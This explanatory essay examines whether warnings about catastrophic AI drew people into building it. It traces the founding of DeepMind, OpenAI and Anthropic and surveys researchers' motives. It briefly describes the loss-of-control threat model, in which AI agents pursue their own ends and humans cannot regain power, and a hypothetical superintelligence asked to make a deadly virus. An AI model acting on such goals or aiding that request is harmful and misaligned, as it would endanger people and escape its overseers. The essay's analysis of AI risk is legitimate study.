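# Can warnings about dangerous AI attract people to building it?

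## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

For more than twenty years, a small but growing number of people have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause great harm, even human extinction. Most of them hope to slow the technology down or make it safer. Some observers suspect that the warnings also attract a few people to building it, because someone who hears that a machine could one day end civilisation may conclude that AI is the most important thing they could work on. People mostly make this argument in tweets, podcasts and forum threads, and they often mean different things by it.

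Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who has also written a book on neural networks, claimed on Twitter in January 2021 that warnings about AI had drawn people into the field. He asked whether anything had yet clearly reduced the risk from AI, and answered that, as far as he could tell, "talking a lot about AI risk has clearly increased it quite a bit". His evidence was that many of the most talented people he knew in AI had gone into it under the influence of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known book-length warning. Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* quotes this remark and a fuller one, in which Nielsen makes two separate points. The first is that arguments about safety had probably sped up progress towards human-level AI, and the second is that they had done little to make such systems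 safer.

Nielsen shares the worry behind the warnings, but he objects to its side effects. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he recounts that he worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015, then came to doubt that he should, and even considered taking his book offline.

The remark reached a wider audience in July 2021 through Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation he described as by far the largest philanthropic funder of work on the long-term future. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing in clear and direct ways*, Berger said Nielsen believed that concern about AI catastrophe among people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had helped bring about the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. This is more specific than Nielsen's two remarks on the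 wiki, which name no company. Berger would not say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad. He thought it showed how well-meant efforts to raise awareness of a risk could do harm, and he had not seen the movement grapple with it much.

### Who warns, and about what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Many of the people who build them are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Nielsen defines as a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent human, or better. Superintelligence, the next step, is a system that does them far better. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, while safety work is technical or policy work meant to reduce the harm they could do.

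A risk message is any public warning that advanced AI could cause very great harm. The most familiar version is about loss of control, in which people build agents more capable than themselves, the agents pursue their own ends, and humanity cannot take back the power it has handed over. Another version is about AI that does what it is told. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist who asks an obedient superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. For Nielsen, the common element is the power that such systems confer, whoever holds it. This matters for the recruitment question because the prospect of that power makes the warning frightening and would also interest an investor.

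Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell give these warnings, as do writers and campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AGI would probably kill everyone. More surprisingly, people who run or fund AI companies give them too. Sam Altman wrote about the danger in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. Elon Musk urged a meeting of US governors to regulate AI in 2017, while he was funding OpenAI, as Gregory recounts in the newsletter *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*. Other prominent technologists, including Andrew Ng and Marc Andreessen, dismiss the concern. The effect of a warning probably depends on who gives it, because campaigners usually ask people to stop building AI, while company heads are hiring people to build it.

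A recruitment effect occurs when a risk message leads someone into capabilities work who would not otherwise have entered it. In later writing, from 2025, Nielsen makes a related argument that safety researchers speed AI up because their techniques make better products. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, began developing it in the mid-2010s, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass-market success. If Nielsen is right, a warning could speed AI up by drawing people into safety research, even if it persuaded no one to work on capabilities. That would be a real drawback of warnings, but it would not show that they attract people to building dangerous AI.

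### The attention hazard

Bostrom had already named the general problem in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, which catalogues the ways in which spreading true information can cause harm or help someone to cause it. One of these is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to harmful facts does damage even if they are already public. Bostrom argues that somebody who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods and does not know which are worth the effort. If the authorities talk constantly about defence against engineered viruses, they have told that person where to look.

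Berger's worry in the interview fits this pattern closely. Suppose that one in every thousand people who start to think about humanity's vast future decides they would rather end it, and that ending it is a thousand times easier than protecting it. That person then does slightly more harm than the other 999 do good, so drawing attention to the subject is harmful overall, even though almost everyone it reaches means well.

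The argument fits AI less well. Bostrom's adversary is already looking for a weapon, so a warning only has to point him to one. An engineer who reads *Superintelligence* and joins a laboratory may want to make money, work on an interesting problem, or save the world. A warning still narrows the search, because a gifted graduate could go into any of a hundred fields and the warning singles one out. But it also has to make the graduate want to enter that field.

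A warning is also more likely to attract people to building a technology when that technology is obscure. In 2005, few scientists would discuss AGI seriously, so a warning about it introduced listeners to an idea they were unlikely to hear about elsewhere. The same warning tells people much less now that more than a billion of them use AI products.

### The links in the chain

Spelled out, the claim requires five things to happen in order:

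1. A person hears the warning.
2. AI becomes salient to them, meaning that it comes readily to mind as something worth attention.
3. Working on it, or paying for it, looks attractive.
4. They enter capabilities work, and would not have done so otherwise.
5. AI progresses faster as a result.

Even if very few people take each step, warnings could still have an effect. Suppose a book has 100,000 readers. If one in ten starts to take AI seriously, one in fifty of those finds the idea of building it appealing, and one in ten of those changes career because of it, the book has produced twenty recruits. Whether twenty people matter depends almost entirely on who they are. Twenty junior programmers would have no noticeable effect on the industry, but one founder of a leading company might.

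The best evidence on the first link is dated records, such as emails, early interviews and lists of who attended which meeting. Researchers can also survey people about what they read before they chose the field. Influence is hard to establish because the people who warned about AGI and the people who wanted to build it often moved in the same small circles. One commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a 2023 forum post, objects to describing Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as influenced by the safety writers, since he came out of the same milieu and did much to popularise the term "AGI" himself. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence. Nielsen describes builders who sneer at safety writers as "a bunch of bloggers" and then talk about timelines, takeoffs and alignment, all concepts that those bloggers developed or spread. This shows that the builders absorbed the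 ideas, but they could have done so after they took the job.

The cleanest evidence that warnings make AI more salient would be an experiment that gives a warning to a random half of a group and then measures how much importance each half attaches to AI. Outside the laboratory, many other things also draw attention to AI. Alan Turing imagined intelligent machines in the 1950s, the first workshop on the subject was held in the same decade, and science fiction has kept the idea in circulation since. Nielsen uses the word "hyper-entity" for an imagined future object, such as a city on Mars, that people can treat as a shared goal before anyone knows how to make it. At certain San Francisco parties, he writes, one can meet hundreds of people who have arranged their lives around AGI, which did not exist when he wrote. He calls shared belief "the most valuable accelerant of AGI today". A vivid warning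 adds to that belief even if the person giving it begs the audience not to act on it.

Yet Nielsen also thinks AGI would come considerably later if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War did in its later stages. So salience can either hasten AGI or delay it, and the main dispute is over the third link, attraction.

The 2023 post is the most explicit attempt to say how the attraction might work. The title of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* alludes to a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and rodents, and its author's thesis is that talk of doom and progress in AI similarly feed each other. The author suggests these routes from the first to the second:

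- Technical people hear about doom and find the problem "technically sweet", too elegant to leave alone.
- They conclude that a race is on, and want to be in it.
- They conclude that somebody will build the technology regardless, so that staying out achieves nothing.
- Funders and executives see a huge or disruptive opportunity, or decide that the technology is inevitable, and put money in.

One commenter put the last of these as a joke, saying that a machine powerful enough to kill everybody must also be powerful enough to make its owners billionaires.

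These are conjectures about what people "might decide", and the author names no engineer or investor who made any of these decisions. The only testimony in the post is Altman's remark that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", which bears on the founding of the companies. The author also admits to not being fully confident that the evidence adds up to a true or useful framework. The list leaves out fear, which Gregory puts at the centre of the story. Some of the people most worried about AI may have decided to build it because they did not trust anyone else to do it carefully. AI looked more urgent than tempting to them, so a test that measured only whether warnings make AI seem exciting would miss them.

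Researchers running an experiment on attraction would therefore have to ask people what they would do (apply for a job, invest, change degree) as well as how they feel. They would also have to look beyond the average response, because a warning could put off 95 listeners out of 100 and strongly attract the other five. A poll would show that warning as successful, but if those five were unusually able and ambitious, it would have missed the most important effect.

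The fourth link is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the warning. People can often say what first interested them in a field, but they are much less able to say what they would have done if they had never picked up that book, especially when the field also offers high pay and absorbing problems. The best evidence would compare similar people who did and did not encounter the warnings early on. It would also have to count departures, including Nielsen's own. He mentions others, including Hinton and Christiano, who he believes gave up a great deal of money out of concern for safety.

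Even if a warning does recruit someone to build AI, the recruit may change nothing, because a rival might have done the same work a few months later. The forum commenters disagree about whether this was true of OpenAI. One doubts that it was pivotal for AI progress, compared with what would have happened if nobody had founded it, while another thinks its actions did speed progress up. To settle this, we would need to know how far behind the nearest competitor was, and whether the recruit brought new money and attention into the field or only drew on what was already there.

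The fact that warnings about AI and investment in AI have grown together doesn't bear on any of the five links. The 2023 post gives good reasons to expect this pattern even if no warning ever recruited anybody. Better AI makes warnings more newsworthy. Yudkowsky wrote about doom for many years, but got his article in *Time* and his TED talk only after AI had made striking advances.

### "It has happened" and "it does harm"

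Nielsen's first remark conflates a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim is that a risk message has led at least one person into capabilities work who would not otherwise have gone into it. His acquaintances are second-hand evidence for this, and one well-documented case would establish it. The strong claim is that warnings do net harm, which his acquaintances cannot show, however talented they are. For it to hold, the people warnings recruited must outweigh those they deterred, the recruits' work must have brought powerful systems forward, the earlier arrival must have made catastrophe more likely, and this harm must exceed the benefit of any caution, research and regulation the warnings produced. Nielsen saw the need for the last condition, so he added that the arguments had done little for safety. Issawiki therefore classifies his view as an argument about differential progress,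 which depends on whether capabilities advanced faster than safety.

Someone can also accept the weak claim about 2010 but think the effect is negligible now. Several commenters on the 2023 post take roughly this position. They think warnings probably mattered when AGI was a fringe idea, but expect profit, power and status to attract nearly everyone who joins the field from now on.

The strong claim also depends on what would have happened without the warnings. One commenter asks whether things would have gone better if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written anything. Another points out that if people build whatever anyone calls dangerous, silence won't save them, because they will still build it, perhaps a little later, and nobody will have prepared. Nielsen's later work also tends to support warning people. In 2024 he credited the treaties on nuclear proliferation and the ozone layer to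 a common pattern in which people respond better the worse the threat they anticipate, which requires somebody to describe the threat. In 2025 he published a long warning himself.

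## Did warnings help to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

If warnings have drawn anyone important into building AI, the most likely examples are the people who started and funded DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). At all three companies, some founders or early investors were talking about the danger of AI before they got involved. This suggests that warnings may have drawn them in, but we would see the same pattern if people who take AGI seriously tend both to fear it and to want to build it.

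The evidence needs some care because much of it consists of accounts people gave after the companies had become very valuable. Two of those people, Musk and Altman, spent the spring of 2026 fighting each other in court.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London to build AGI. Legg had early contact with the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian branch, so he certainly knew about the warnings. It is much less clear whether they gave him the idea of building AGI.

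EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) traces the idea to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book of forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Influenced by the book, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%, then returned to university for a doctorate. Kurzweil was looking forward to these machines, so if his book recruited Legg, it did so by promoting them rather than warning about them. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), was also mostly about what intelligence is. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he had been looking for a clean mathematical way to define and measure it.

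These are recollections from 2023, and people tidy up their motives in hindsight. The best document from the time is Wood's blog post *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), about a talk Legg gave to 50 people in London on 31 October 2009. Legg spent about the first 100 minutes on learning algorithms, including one that had taught itself simple computer games such as Pac-Man, and then turned to how the brain learns from reward. On the last of his 43 slides, he predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, some with access to the largest supercomputers, and that nobody would have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

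The year before DeepMind began, Legg himself warned about the dangers of advanced AI at the end of a long talk on how to build it. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated but seems to predate DeepMind, Despres asked what he was working on. Legg listed financial markets, learning algorithms, neural networks and, last, the safety of advanced AI.

Legg's views in 2011 partly explain why someone who believed AI was this dangerous would still build it. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, but he thought safety was a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a machine safe before understanding how it would work. For someone with this view, building AGI is part of making it safe. He also said greater awareness of the risk could be a double-edged sword, because companies or governments that panicked in secret might start an arms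 race.

Legg seems to have already wanted to build AGI and to have taken the warnings seriously along the way. They may have made the work feel more urgent to him, but his career can be explained without them.

There is a stronger case that the warnings helped DeepMind raise some of its money. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of superhuman machines, because he wanted a minute with its funder, the investor Peter Thiel. The magazine relied mostly on anonymous sources, but Hassabis later confirmed that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced them, and that Hassabis used chess to get Thiel's attention. Thiel and his firm became DeepMind's first major investor, putting in £1.4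 million at a time when few people were interested in AI.

Nothing here suggests that Thiel invested out of fear. 1843 describes him as believing in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did, and he had told the 2009 Summit that a robot uprising was not his biggest worry. Yudkowsky had helped to create the circle in which an AGI enthusiast with no money could meet a rich one, which may have mattered enormously to DeepMind. But the introduction was not itself a warning about risk, and Yudkowsky could have made it even if he had thought AGI would be harmless.

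Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, fits the claim better. In a May 2011 phone call, written up in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. By then he put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill us in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, and said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not". Someone with these beliefs has an obvious reason to back a start-up whose founders share them. But that doesn't establish why Tallinn invested, and DeepMind had attracted Thiel without this motive.

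Musk met Hassabis about two years after Thiel did and showed him round the SpaceX rocket factory. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow. Musk, who had never thought of that, was speechless, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. If this account is right, a warning about AI from someone raising funds brought money into capabilities work.

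An older version of the same conversation appears in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical forum post from 2017 that quotes it from a profile of Musk. In this version, Musk brings up rogue AI as a reason to have a refuge on Mars, and Hassabis, amused, says that the AI would come too. Musk already knew about the danger, on this account, so Hassabis can't have introduced him to it. The two versions disagree on this key point, and both come from well after the event.

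*Book review*, a 2026 forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, suggests that Musk also helped to prompt Google's purchase of DeepMind by bragging about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Metz and colleagues attribute the purchase to a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari games, which would have impressed Page whoever had invested.

DeepMind's founders were concerned enough about AI's dangers to accept less money for the company. When Google and Facebook tried to buy it, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them a bigger payout but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Warnings about AI shaped the terms on which DeepMind built it. Without the warnings, Legg and Hassabis would probably still have wanted to build AI,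 but they might have had to wait longer for funding.

### OpenAI

OpenAI left better records, because its founders discussed their plans by email and one of them later sued the others. Before they founded it, Musk and Altman had both warned publicly about AI. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing it was like "summoning the demon". In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also recommended Bostrom's book.

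On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked what Musk thought of Y Combinator starting a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

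In February Altman described AI as a mortal danger, and in May he proposed to build it, partly because of who else might build it. This is probably the best documentary evidence that a warning helped to start an AI company. But he was writing to Musk, who was very rich and known to be frightened of AI. According to *Book review*, Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind and lost it to Google in 2014. Anybody who wanted Musk's money would have made the pitch in these terms, whatever their own motives.

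Musk tells the story differently. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accuses Altman and others of betraying its original purpose as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as telling the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Page meant someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

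Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place this quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page described a future in which people merged with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that this would doom humanity. The plan for OpenAI came out of a dinner he had a few weeks later with Altman and several researchers.

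If the July date is right, Musk's testimony can't be the whole truth, because Altman had proposed the project in May. But the quarrel may well explain why Musk committed to it. He already had a grievance against Google, and now its chief executive had said, as Musk understood him, that he didn't much mind if machines replaced humans.

Both sides at the trial had reasons to slant their accounts of OpenAI's founding. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle and was running a competing AI company. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Savitt also asked Musk about emails from before the founding, in which Musk had discussed making OpenAI an ordinary for-profit company. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. He agreed that he had at first sought a majority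 stake and four of the seven board seats, but said that new shareholders would have diluted his control over time. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that Musk also wanted control to pass to his children.

A desire for control would explain much of Musk's behaviour even if he had no fear of AI, so we can't tell from his conduct at OpenAI which of the two motivated him. This doesn't show that his fear was fake. A person who thinks that AI could kill everyone, and who trusts nobody else to handle it, has an unusually strong reason to want control.

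Many of the other early staff did not need a warning to become interested in AI. The podcast episode *EP 7* describes a 2015 meeting attended by Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk. Sutskever helped to found OpenAI later that year, but by the time of the meeting he was already a leading researcher in deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The meeting may have affected where he worked, but he had entered capabilities work years earlier.

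Of the three companies, OpenAI is the clearest case of warnings helping to found an AI lab. Without them, Altman might still have started an AI company, but he would have needed a different pitch and probably a different first donor.

### "If someone will build it anyway, better us"

Altman's email contains, in a few lines, an argument that people at all three companies have used. It is more persuasive in a few lines than when spelled out:

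1. People can build an AI that would destroy humanity if they built it carelessly.
2. Nobody can prevent this AI from being built.
3. The people who are likely to build it first won't be careful enough.
4. We would be more careful.
5. If we join in, we have a decent chance of getting there first, or of making the others more careful.
6. Our joining in won't make everybody hurry so much that it cancels the benefit.

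A warning about AI leads people to build it only if they also think AI is inevitable and have a high opinion of themselves. People who accept the warning but think AI can be stopped will campaign for a ban, and those with a humbler view of themselves will stay out of the way. Silicon Valley had plenty of people who met both conditions, which may be why the warnings had this effect there.

The second step, that AGI can't be stopped, was a guess in 2015. Few people had tried to stop AGI, because few believed in it. The claim also tends to be self-fulfilling, since everyone who joins the race because they believe it makes AGI harder to stop.

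Page's remarks gave Musk some reason to believe the third step, that the others are careless. But Google's main AGI effort was DeepMind, whose founders shared Musk's worry and had turned down money to get an ethics board. Musk hosted that board's first meeting at SpaceX in August 2015, while he was planning a rival. Tallinn, who knew people at both companies, did think OpenAI was in the better position. In Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, a 2019 interview, he said that people at OpenAI had cared about safety from the start, whereas DeepMind had "tacked" it on later.

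Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Musk then decided that nobody should trust Google with DeepMind, and Amodei later decided that OpenAI had become too commercial. At most one of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can have been the safest, and it is hard to see how the founders of any of them could have judged their own group fairly.

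The fifth step works against the fourth, because staying near the front is extremely expensive. Gregory recounts that in 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an email that included the line "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Less than a week later, Musk asked US governors to regulate AI. In the same year, OpenAI's leaders realised that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI. He may be right, but investors want products, and pressure to release products is one reason the founders distrusted Google.

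Critics attacked the sixth step first. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that DeepMind used to be so far ahead that it could have stopped to check its work before doing anything dangerous. Once it had a credible competitor, it could no longer risk the delay, however good its intentions. OpenAI also planned to publish its research, which would help less careful groups catch up. The post's author had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk, and none would say, as their own opinion, that it had been a good idea as conceived.

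A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this step. Suppose that Google, working alone, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A newcomer with a 10% chance joins in, and the two are equally likely to finish first. If Google carries on as before, the overall risk falls to 15%. If Google hurries and its risk rises to 30%, the overall risk is back to 20%. If the newcomer hurries too and its own risk rises to 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, higher than if it had never joined.

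Nobody knows the real numbers, but Google seems to have hurried. When ChatGPT became a success, Metz and colleagues write, people at Google "scurried to release their own chatbot". This is evidence that Google sped up its product releases, which may or may not mean its research became less careful.

### Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky

In a February 2023 tweet, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the idea, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

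Altman's claim about DeepMind is correct, because the introduction to Thiel did happen, but the introduction was not a warning and Altman was not there. He has first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding, so his account of it is the most direct testimony anyone has given that warnings drew people into building AI.

There are good reasons to doubt Altman's account of Yudkowsky's influence, though. Altman wrote it more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, about his best-known critic, who was warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for his role, which suggests that he was teasing him. In his email of May 2015, Altman gave different reasons for starting an AI project. He thought the development of AI was almost certainly inevitable and wanted someone other than Google to do it first. The book he had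 recommended that February was by Bostrom, not Yudkowsky. It is also hard to believe that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI more than anyone else, because Geoffrey Hinton and his students had shown the whole industry how well neural networks could work.

Altman's tweet is still some evidence, because he was in a position to know and had no obvious need to share the credit. But "got many of us interested" is a weaker claim than "we would otherwise have done something else", and only the second describes a recruitment effect.

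### Anthropic

Years before he co-founded Anthropic, which he now leads, Dario Amodei was discussing AI danger with the people who warned about it. On the 2011 phone call, Tallinn said that working on AI safety was like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough to say so. He said that the actions they associated with defusing the bomb were perhaps "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". His reply is one of the earliest statements of the worry that warnings and safety work might backfire.

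On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoc in biophysics at Stanford, attended a longer meeting about the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. MIRI lists the other participants as Yudkowsky, its executive director Luke Muehlhauser, the computer science student Jacob Steinhardt, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad.

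The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), does not fit well with a simple story of warnings recruiting Amodei, because he spends much of it disagreeing. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to maximise smiles might cover the universe with smiling faces, but Amodei and Steinhardt thought such failures implausible. Amodei also doubted that a system would be dangerous merely because it used the opaque statistical methods then common in computer vision. He expected that someone, probably Google, would match the human visual system within 10 or 20 years.

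People who only half agree with a warning about AI may conclude that the problem is real but that sensible people could solve it. That would make them more willing to join an AI company than people who agree entirely and conclude that nobody should build AI. Amodei seems to have been closer to half agreeing. He went to work on AI at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014. In 2015, shortly before starting OpenAI, Altman published the second half of his blog post on the danger of AI. He thanked three of the five people at the 2013 meeting, Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, for reading drafts.

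At the same meeting, Karnofsky hypothesised that once people recognise a technology as dangerous, you can expect them to treat it seriously and cooperate. He thought MIRI should persuade mainstream AI researchers that the danger was real and get them both to be careful and to work on it. He also suggested checking the hypothesis against other dangerous technologies. Amodei agreed that people take such risks seriously, and mentioned that the US military research agency DARPA had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

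Yudkowsky was less hopeful. He brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who struggled to get anyone to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, and doubted that a letter to the president would work again. But he thought the government might spend $100 million on AI if recognised AI leaders told politicians they needed it to fend off terrorists. In other words, he expected politicians to hear that AI was powerful and miss the part about making it safe. Critics now say his own warnings had roughly that effect.

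Muehlhauser worried that people could use what they learned about Friendly AI to build AGI, and said "somebody will do that". Yudkowsky added that only about a tenth of the problem concerned the AI's goals, while the rest was building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. If he was right, a group that had nearly solved safety would also have nearly solved AGI. But this, like Nielsen's point about safety techniques, would not be a recruitment effect.

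Karnofsky was right that people who recognised the danger would take it seriously. They set up ethics boards, nonprofit structures and safety teams, but they cooperated much less than he hoped. The danger also became a reason to fund a leading AI company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the largest grant it had made so far, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the grant. According to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the hope was that he would be a good influence there.

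The people giving the warnings were also thinking about building AI. At the meeting, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem, and summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it". Muehlhauser acknowledged the common objection that a small nonprofit could hardly build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. So listeners in this circle heard that AI was dangerous and, often in the same conversation, that careful people ought to build a safe one first, which Altman and Amodei could act on by deciding that they were careful enough.

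Anthropic began with a quarrel inside OpenAI. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought that OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 was making the company too commercial. He and other researchers tried to get the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, to build AI with very tight controls. Two years later it accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Metz and colleagues based this account on interviews with five unnamed people after the two companies had become competitors.

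Anthropic's founders were already doing capabilities work when they started the company, and had just built one of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Without warnings, most of them would presumably have stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google. So concern about danger probably explains why Anthropic exists as a separate company, but it brought few new people into building AI at the time. The main harm, if there was any, came from adding another competitor, which is the sixth step of the argument.

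It is less clear whether the warnings drew Amodei himself into AI. He had heard them before he worked in the field, but he joined just as it was becoming exciting to quantitative scientists in general. As a biophysicist interested in how brains compute, he might easily have made the same move without ever hearing of Yudkowsky.

### Deep learning, money and older ambitions

In the autumn of 2012 Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu offered them $12 million to join the company. Hinton did not know what the three of them were worth, so he organised an auction. DeepMind soon dropped out, Microsoft dropped out twice, and Hinton stopped the bidding between Google and Baidu at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. As Metz and colleagues tell it, the bidders had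 seen that the technology worked and wanted the people who could improve it, and nobody was acting on a warning.

Google's purchase of DeepMind, the salaries that OpenAI had to match and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI all make sense as responses to a technology that was improving quickly and might become extremely profitable. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he gave up on the idea when he saw what large companies would pay for researchers.

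Tallinn said in the Palladium interview that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had no safety researchers and, from what he had heard, a culture that was "effectively against talking about safety". He said its head, Jeff Dean, acknowledged the problem but left his staff to their own devices. Tallinn's account of the culture is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, people who mostly ignored the warnings built one of the strongest AI groups in the world. His interviewer listed other attractions of AGI, including intellectual interest, economic and military value, and utopian hopes, all of which would have existed without Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings.

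DeepMind was already two years old when the 2012 results came out, so they can't explain its founding, but ambition can. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a game developer and a neuroscientist before he started the company. In a conversation with Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, which McDowell (2026) wrote up, he recalled the plan he had pitched to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else". He said that the investors were confused, but that he and his colleagues meant it. Like Legg's Kurzweil story, this is a recollection from after the company had become a great success. But the plan fits what Legg was telling his audience in 2009, and it contains no reference to danger.

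These rival explanations are strongest for the period after 2012. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all spending heavily on AI by the time Altman wrote to Musk. Without OpenAI, its researchers could have done similar work elsewhere, although perhaps not with the same determination to build the largest possible language models. In 2010 far less money was available, and a start-up that wanted to build AGI could easily have failed to raise any. Thiel's £1.4 million may therefore have made more difference than Musk's $38 million, and Thiel was much less worried about AI than Musk was.

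## How do people say they first became interested in AI?

The founders of the leading companies have often described how they became interested in AI, but they are a tiny part of the field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, counted 165,226 different authors on a set of 43,325 AI papers that appeared online between 2020 and early 2024. If warnings had drawn 1% of these people into AI, that would be more than 1,600 people, and the simplest way to find them would be to ask researchers how they became interested in the field.

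No researcher appears to have published a survey that asks people in capabilities work what first drew them to AI and lists the danger as a possible answer. Such a survey would provide the most direct evidence about the recruitment effect, and it wouldn't be very expensive to run. The nearest data come from research on other questions, such as why researchers took a particular job or what worries them about AI now.

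### Why AI researchers take the jobs they take

The most careful survey of career motives comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) found email addresses for 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at top American universities between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 254 (11%) completed the survey.

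In one question, respondents rated how important some features of a job were to them. Between 64% and 70% gave the top rating to each of four features: opportunities to grow, good colleagues, the freedom to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half gave it to location, salary and the chance to do some good in the world.

None of the options mentioned danger, so a graduate who had gone into AI to prevent human extinction would have had to choose "positive social impact", as would one who hoped to cure cancer. The survey also asked about a decision made too late to show what first interested people in AI, because everyone in it had already spent years on AI before choosing the job. Most of them must have started their doctorates before *Superintelligence*, the best-known warning, came out in 2014, so it can't have been what drew them to the field.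 The results might be quite different for people who finished in 2026.

Interesting technical challenges seem to matter a lot to the respondents. That fits ordinary curiosity just as well as it fits the idea that some engineers hear warnings about dangerous AI and find the problem "technically sweet", and the respondents had no way to tell CSET which they meant.

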